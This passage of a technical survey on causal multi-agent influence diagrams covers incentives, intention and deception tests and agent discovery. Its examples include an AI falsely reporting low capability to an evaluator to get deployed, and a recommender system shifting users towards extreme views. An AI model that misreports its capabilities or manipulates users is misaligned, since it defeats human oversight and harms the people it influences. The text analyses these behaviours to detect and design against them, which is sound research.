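Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their diagrams are equivalent to game trees with the same kinds of belief, and that a Nash equilibrium exists if the game is finite and has perfect recall. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to that agent's own beliefs. A policy must cover every situation in every subjective diagram, including those the agent considers impossible.

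The human is certain that the imagined game is not real, so any behaviour there is a best response. For example, the human might toss a coin in the imagined game to decide whether to deploy the AI. The AI, which believes that game is real, then has the same chance of deployment whatever it reports, so every reporting policy is a best response for it. The Nash equilibria therefore range from the AI always reporting truthfully and the real human always deploying it, to the AI always reporting the opposite of its capability and the real human never deploying it.

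These predictions are odd because the AI thinks the human believes in the imagined game and wants to do well in it, so the AI has no reason to expect a coin toss. Nash equilibrium requires each agent to respond well to the others' policies, but it doesn't require an agent to expect others to act sensibly given the beliefs it attributes to them.

Bayesian equilibrium, a stricter concept, requires agents to play best responses under every set of beliefs in the model. Foxabbott and colleagues don't apply it to their diagrams because it concerns a stage of the game before the agents' beliefs are settled, and the diagrams don't represent that stage.

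### Recursive best response

Their alternative assumes that real agents think only a limited number of steps ahead. A subjective diagram has depth 0 if it fixes the policies of all agents except one, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. A diagram of depth k contains beliefs about diagrams of depth k − 1 or less. The method solves the innermost problems first, replaces the relevant agents' beliefs with the resulting policies, and repeats this until it reaches the true game.

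For the evaluation example, Foxabbott and colleagues use depth 3 and suppose that the AI thinks the human expects truthful reports. The method then takes three steps:

1. The human whom the AI imagines trusts the reports and wants low capability, so this human deploys the AI only if it reports "low".
2. The AI expects this, so it always reports "low".
3. The real human expects the AI to report "low", sees its true capability, and deploys it only if the report is true.

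The result is the probability of 0.9 calculated above. Every agent now acts sensibly given its beliefs and expects the agents it imagines to do the same, down to the point where the reasoning stops.

The method also requires each agent to be open-minded, meaning that for every situation it might face, it gives positive probability to at least one diagram in which that situation can arise. Otherwise, the agent could face a situation in which it has no beliefs from which to choose an action.

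### Where the reasoning has to stop

The starting assumption can determine the result. Suppose the true game and the AI's mistake about it stay the same, but the AI instead thinks that the human expects it always to report the opposite of its capability. The imagined human then deploys the AI only if it reports "high", so the AI always reports "high". The real human deploys it only when its capability really is high, and the chance of deployment falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

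In the hiring game, too, the prediction depends on where the reasoning starts. If it starts from a worker who expects the employer to hire only graduates, hard workers study and the employer hires them. If it starts from a worker who expects the employer to hire nobody, nobody studies and the employer rejects every applicant. These are the two equilibria of the original game. Limiting the depth of reasoning gives a single prediction here only because the modeller's choice of starting point in effect selects one of them.

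A network of influence diagrams doesn't need such a starting point. Its blocks can refer to each other in a cycle, as when Bob models Alice as modelling Bob, and an equilibrium of the large MAID determines all the strategies together. Gal and Pfeffer exclude only cycles in which one agent models itself at every step. The disadvantage is that a network, like any other game, may have several equilibria.

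| | Networks of influence diagrams | I-DIDs | Incomplete-information MAIDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the modeller must supply | a block for each mental model, and the probability that each agent uses it | one agent's beliefs about candidate models of the others | the true game, and every agent's beliefs about the possible diagrams |
| Solution | equilibrium of one large MAID | best response to beliefs | Nash equilibrium, or recursive best response |
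| Main cost | a larger game to solve | models that multiply at each step | many beliefs to specify, with no single graph of the whole |
| Where reasoning about others stops | nowhere, if blocks form a cycle | level 0 | depth 0 for recursive best response; nowhere for Nash equilibrium |

Because an incomplete-information MAID has no single graph, the graphical tests described earlier apply only within each subjective diagram. They can show whether the AI's decision relies on the human's in the game the AI believes it is playing, but not whether a change in that belief would matter.

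## Causal readings and uses in the study of AI systems

A plain MAID gives the probability of one variable given an observation of another. It can predict what would happen if somebody changed a variable from outside only if its arrows also represent causes. An arrow from Temperament to Degree and an arrow from Degree to Temperament can fit the same probabilities, but only the second implies that making people study could make them hard-working. Hammond and colleagues (2023) call a MAID a causal game if its arrows are causal, so that changing a variable can affect only the variables downstream of it.

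The simplest intervention fixes a variable's value. One deletes the arrows into the variable, replaces its factor in the joint distribution with 1 for the chosen value, and leaves the other factors alone. The notation for giving everyone a degree is do(degree). In the equilibrium of the hiring game where hard workers study and the employer hires only graduates,

P(lazy | degree) = 0, but P(lazy | do(degree)) = P(lazy) = 1/2.

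A worker who chose to take a degree must be hard-working and gets a payoff of 3. If the government makes every worker take a degree and the employer keeps its hiring rule, lazy workers also study and get the job. The average payoff is then 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × (−1) = 1.

### Changes that the agents know about

The employer may not keep its hiring rule. Hammond and colleagues distinguish post-policy interventions, which happen after agents choose their policies, from pre-policy interventions, which agents know about when choosing. If the employer knows that degrees are compulsory, it knows that a degree carries no information about temperament. Hiring a graduate would then lose 1 on average, so the employer rejects everyone.

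| Every worker must take a degree | Employer keeps its earlier rule | Employer knows before choosing its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Employer hires | everyone | nobody |
| Worker's expected payoff | 1 | −4 |
| Employer's expected payoff | −1 | 0 |

One answers a post-policy question by solving the original game and then changing the outcome, and a pre-policy question by changing the game and then solving it. The distinction depends on whether the agents know about the change when they choose their policies, regardless of when it was made. For example, a law passed ten years ago is a post-policy intervention for an employer who has never heard of it.

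The mechanised graph, which has a node for each decision rule, represents both post-policy and pre-policy interventions. A post-policy intervention sets Degree, and no arrow leads from Degree to the employer's rule, so that rule stays the same. A pre-policy intervention sets the worker's rule to "always study", and an arrow leads from that rule to the employer's rule, which can change in response. Setting a rule also differs from observing one. No equilibrium of the hiring game includes "always study", so the theory makes no prediction for someone who observes workers following that rule, but it does predict what happens if the government imposes it.

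The answer can depend on the equilibrium, as predictions from an observation can. If nobody studied before the law and the employer rejected everybody, compulsory degrees give the worker −4 whether or not the employer knows about the law.

Often only some agents know about an intervention. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) let each agent respond only to the interventions it can see. They prove that any intervention can be built from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable.

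Suppose the government introduces a grant that reduces a lazy worker's cost of studying from 6 to 4. Starting from the equilibrium where hard workers study, the effect depends on who has heard of the grant:

| Who knows about the grant | Worker's expected payoff | Employer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 1.5 | 2 |
| workers only | 2 | −1 |
| workers and employer | 1 | 0 |

If only workers know about the grant, lazy workers study too, and the employer hires them all. If the employer also knows, the old equilibrium disappears. In the new one, all hard workers and two thirds of lazy workers study, and the employer hires 80% of graduates. The equilibrium where nobody studies also remains. A grant that everyone knows about makes workers worse off than no grant, because a degree becomes less convincing evidence that a worker is hard-working.

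### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a particular worker didn't take a degree and the employer rejected them. To find what they would have got with a degree, we first update the probabilities using this observation, which shows that the worker is lazy. We then impose the degree and compute the result. The employer would have hired this worker, who would have got −1, less than the 1 that an average worker gets from a compulsory degree if the employer follows the same rule.

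Such counterfactual questions need a more detailed model when chance is involved. In a structural causal game, each variable has its own hidden source of randomness, and its value is a fixed function of that source and its other parents. A decision rule doesn't determine this function. For example, suppose an employer hires half of all applicants at random, whatever their education, and rejects a non-graduate. If the employer tosses one coin per applicant and uses the result with or without a degree, a degree would have changed nothing. If it tosses a separate coin for each case, the applicant would have had an even chance of being hired with a degree. Records of past decisions can't distinguish the two methods, because no applicant is observed both with and without a degree. Hammond and colleagues assume separate coins unless the modeller knows otherwise.

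Vonk and colleagues' practical guide to causal games omits counterfactuals because their usefulness in practice is disputed. Interventions are easier to defend, since researchers can sometimes carry them out and compare the results with the prediction.

### A strategic adversary

Vonk and colleagues apply causal games to a security example. A state is militarily strong or weak with equal probability, and it can send a potential adversary either an explicit threat or a vague one. In one equilibrium, the state makes an explicit threat only if it is strong. The adversary can see the state's strength and attacks only if the state is weak, whichever threat it receives.

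An explicit threat is a sign of strength in this equilibrium, so a state that makes one has an expected payoff of 1. If its allies force it to always make explicit threats, its expected payoff is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0, because the adversary still attacks when the state is weak. An analyst with only historical records would find that no explicit threat was ever followed by an attack, and might wrongly conclude that explicit threats prevent attacks. Telling the adversary about the allies' pressure would make no difference, because the adversary doesn't need the threat as evidence of strength, unlike the employer in the hiring game, who has only the degree as evidence.

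An analyst who treats the adversary as an agent also doesn't have to estimate the probability of an attack, because it follows from the adversary's payoffs. But the analyst must then estimate those payoffs and decide which variables are someone's decisions and which are chance events. Vonk and colleagues point out that a state's strength may not be a chance event, because the state can build up its forces. They recommend making this choice based on the research question. They also acknowledge that practical applications of causal game theory are still limited, so there is little evidence about how well such models predict real adversaries.

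### Incentives

Researchers who study AI safety want to know what a system has reason to influence. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues proposed a graphical test for this in diagrams with one agent. An agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. If we treat the employer's rule as fixed, the worker can have such an incentive on Hire but not on Temperament.

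A content recommendation system rewarded for clicks may push users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The diagram then has no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the reward, so under the test, the system has no incentive to change those opinions.

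Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show in *Discovering Agents* that this conclusion depends on where the user model came from. If developers trained it on past clicks, it reflects how people's opinions change when they see recommended content. Had people reacted differently, the model would have predicted different clicks, and the system would have learned a different policy. In the mechanised graph, a path runs from the way opinions change, through the reward, to the system's decision rule. The system is therefore adapting to its influence on people, although the ordinary diagram shows no incentive to do so.

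Two readings of the same diagram thus lead to opposite conclusions about safety. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes. This assumption is often reasonable, but one cannot check it from the ordinary diagram.

### Intention and deception

Structural causal games also provide a test for intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes an approach from earlier work, in which an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would be content with another policy were that outcome guaranteed. The paper's example has an agent that is usually strong but sometimes weak, and an opponent that attacks only if the agent retreats. The agent's best policy is to defend its position whether it is strong or weak. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the agent would be willing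 to retreat when weak, which would be honest. By this test, the agent defends in order to prevent an attack.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), which studies agents that model one another, defines a deceptive policy as one that knowingly gives the victim a false belief. In the formal definition, the victim comes to believe that the deceiver is more likely to be some other type than its actual type.

The grant in the hiring game shows how the two conditions work together. If only the workers know about the grant, lazy workers study and the employer is certain that they are hard-working. The lazy workers wouldn't study if they were sure of the job, so they intend to get hired, and they do it by causing a false belief. Hard workers also study only to get hired, but the belief they cause is true.

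If the employer knows about the grant, the classification is less clear. The employer thinks each graduate has a 60% chance of being hard-working, which is correct for graduates as a group. By the formal definition in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, a lazy graduate still gives the employer a false belief, because the employer thinks the wrong type is more likely. But the employer knows exactly how often lazy workers study and has allowed for it.

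These definitions of intention and deception refer only to behaviour, so a tester can apply them without looking inside the system. But the tester must know what the system would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed, and must choose a policy for comparison. When compared with the honest policy, the agent in the attack example intends to prevent an attack. Comparing it with a different policy might lead to another verdict.

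### Guiding one agent in a team

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses MAIDs to design training for teams of agents that learn from rewards. A team may settle into any of several equilibria, some much better than others. Guiding every agent may be impractical, for instance when many self-driving cars meet at a junction, so the researchers tested whether guiding a single agent would be enough.

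One method gives one agent an additional goal and adds a decision node with an arrow into that agent's decision. In the program, this node is a small neural network that combines the agent's observations with a measure of the additional goal. Its output goes to the part of the agent that evaluates actions. Training aims to maximise the probability of the desired outcome, which combines the team's task with the additional goal.

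The researchers tested this in a navigation game, where agents move simultaneously, and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have incomplete information. In Hanabi, the additional goal was to follow a convention used by human players. The main results were:

- In the navigation game, agents that learned separately did about as well at the team's task as agents trained together by a standard method. In Hanabi, they did as well or better.
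- Guiding all the agents gave similar results on the team's task, but the agents often failed to achieve the additional goal.
- Rewarding the agent for the additional goal without adding the new network achieved that goal, but the team did worse at its main task.

The researchers had predicted the first result from the relevance graph, which has a cycle when there is no guidance. Because of this cycle, agents that learn separately may end up with incompatible rules. The graph the researchers draw for the case with guidance has no cycle.

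The experiments show that the method works in these two games, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. In the unguided diagram, the targeted agent's payoff depends on the other agents' behaviour because that behaviour produces the signal it needs. In the guided diagram, the signal comes from outside. However, the agents in the experiments also share a reward for the team's task. If that reward depends on everyone's actions, adding the missing arrows restores the cycle, because an extra input to one agent's decision doesn't block the path from another agent's rule to the shared reward. The method might help simply by making one agent more predictable.

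The researchers acknowledge that their approach assumes a complete or precisely modelled diagram, which may be hard to obtain in realistic settings. They suggest learning the diagram from data in future work.

### When a group counts as one agent

An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward for each action. The actor tries to get a high prediction, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither directly tries to get a high reward, but the system as a whole seems to.

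Kenton and colleagues use this system to show how a plausible diagram can mislead. If the modeller draws only the critic as an agent, the state of the world doesn't lie on a path from the critic's decision to its utility. The graphical test then wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A diagram with two agents is accurate, but the test was designed for diagrams with one agent. A coarser diagram, in which the whole system is a single agent that maximises the reward, gives the expected answer. Kenton and colleagues did not prove that this simplification was legitimate.

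*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, published in May 2026, counts a group as a collective agent if a simpler model, which treats the group as one rational agent, correctly predicts what the group does. The definition uses two translations from the detailed model to the simple one, one for outcomes and one for interventions. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention first and then applying it in the simple model. The single-agent model of the actor-critic system meets this condition.

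The paper also gives a condition that rules out collective agency. If no component's rule responds to changes elsewhere, and the simple model keeps all the information the group's action depends on, the group can't be an agent whose behaviour responds to its circumstances.

A simulation then tested whether countries behave like single agents. It had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. The baseline prediction was that pollution would not change.

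| Voting method | Total error, countries as agents | Total error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents works well for the first two voting methods and fails for the third, as one might expect if a random citizen's wishes vary from one vote to the next. But the test is less demanding than it looks. The simple model describes each country's preferences with two ratios, and one equation per country can't determine both. The researchers therefore assumed that changes in citizens' preferences affect only one of the ratios, which they know to be true only for the first voting method. With the other ratios fixed, the five adjustable ones can be chosen to match any five pollution levels exactly. The low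 errors therefore show that a neural network can predict the adjustable ratios from citizens' preferences, which is weaker evidence than showing that each country acts like a single agent.

A related problem affects individual agents. The paper notes that anything counts as a rational agent if its utility is constant, because every action is then equally good. It excludes agents whose behaviour never responds to anything, but even then, behaviour alone generally can't identify a unique utility function.

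### The objection from the modeller's choice

Each of these uses starts with somebody deciding which variables are decisions and who wants what. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no objective measurement can replace this judgement. They mainly criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues the goal predicts its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard think such a measure shows only how well a model fits a system.

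The same behaviour can fit several goals. For example, if a mouse in a maze runs towards some cheese, it might want that piece, any cheese or any food, or it might want to keep the cheese from other mice. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so wandering at random is as consistent with wanting cheese as any other behaviour.

With a second mouse, the modeller must also decide whether the mice compete or share the benefit of finding the cheese. This choice changes the payoffs and can change which decisions rely on each other. A mouse that watches the other move first still has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard add that solving such games takes exponential time. That is true of many games, but the road example with 34 plots shows that a diagram's structure can make a large game manageable.

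Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment doesn't establish this, because running each network on both tasks would probably show which one most of them had learned. The weights would then contain the information even though the classifiers failed to extract it.

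They propose watching how systems behave in realistic simulations without first assigning them goals. They accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them.

### Identifying agents by experiment

Kenton and colleagues offer a partial reply by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had changed.

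This definition leads to experiments. To find out whether taking a degree is a decision, and what workers want from it, one could proceed as follows:

1. Change the employer's rule so that graduates no longer get the job, tell the workers, and see whether they study less.
2. Make the degree irrelevant to hiring and free of any cost, and see whether workers still respond to changes in the employer's rule. If they stop responding, they had been studying for the sake of its effects, so Degree is a decision.
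3. Separate the job from everything it leads to, such as a salary, and change the employer's rule again. If workers still respond, they value the job itself. If not, they wanted it only as a means to something else.

Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm that labels the decision and utility nodes and groups them into agents. Tests like these also resolve some of the puzzles about the mouse. An experimenter can put cheese in the empty maze, move it around and see whether the mouse's behaviour changes. Swapping the cheese for bread would help show whether the mouse wants cheese or just food. Each test rules out some descriptions of the mouse's goal, though there will always be finer distinctions to test.

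Applying this to a trained AI system requires deciding whether to test the finished policy or the training process that produced it. A thermostat won't adapt if someone turns the heater into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. A program whose policy no longer changes after training generally won't adapt either, but the same training process in a changed environment would produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore usually count the training process as the agent, rather than the finished policy. A change throughout training corresponds to a pre-policy intervention, and a change in a single episode after training corresponds to a post-policy one. Checking a diagram may then require a new training run for every change, which takes a lot of compute for a large system. If a system can read about a change and adapt to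 it, telling it may be enough, as it is with people.

The algorithm is guaranteed to recover the right diagram only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose optimally in every context, even after an intervention, and must break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way. The algorithm also assigns payoffs by grouping connected decisions and utilities, so it would label two teammates with a single shared payoff as one agent, and a person who made two unrelated decisions as two agents.

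Experiments can show that a diagram is wrong about the variables it contains, but the modeller still chooses which variables to include. For the actor-critic system, experiments would rule out the diagram that doesn't represent the actor as an agent. They wouldn't settle whether to use the two-agent diagram or the coarser single-agent one, because both correctly predict what the system does.
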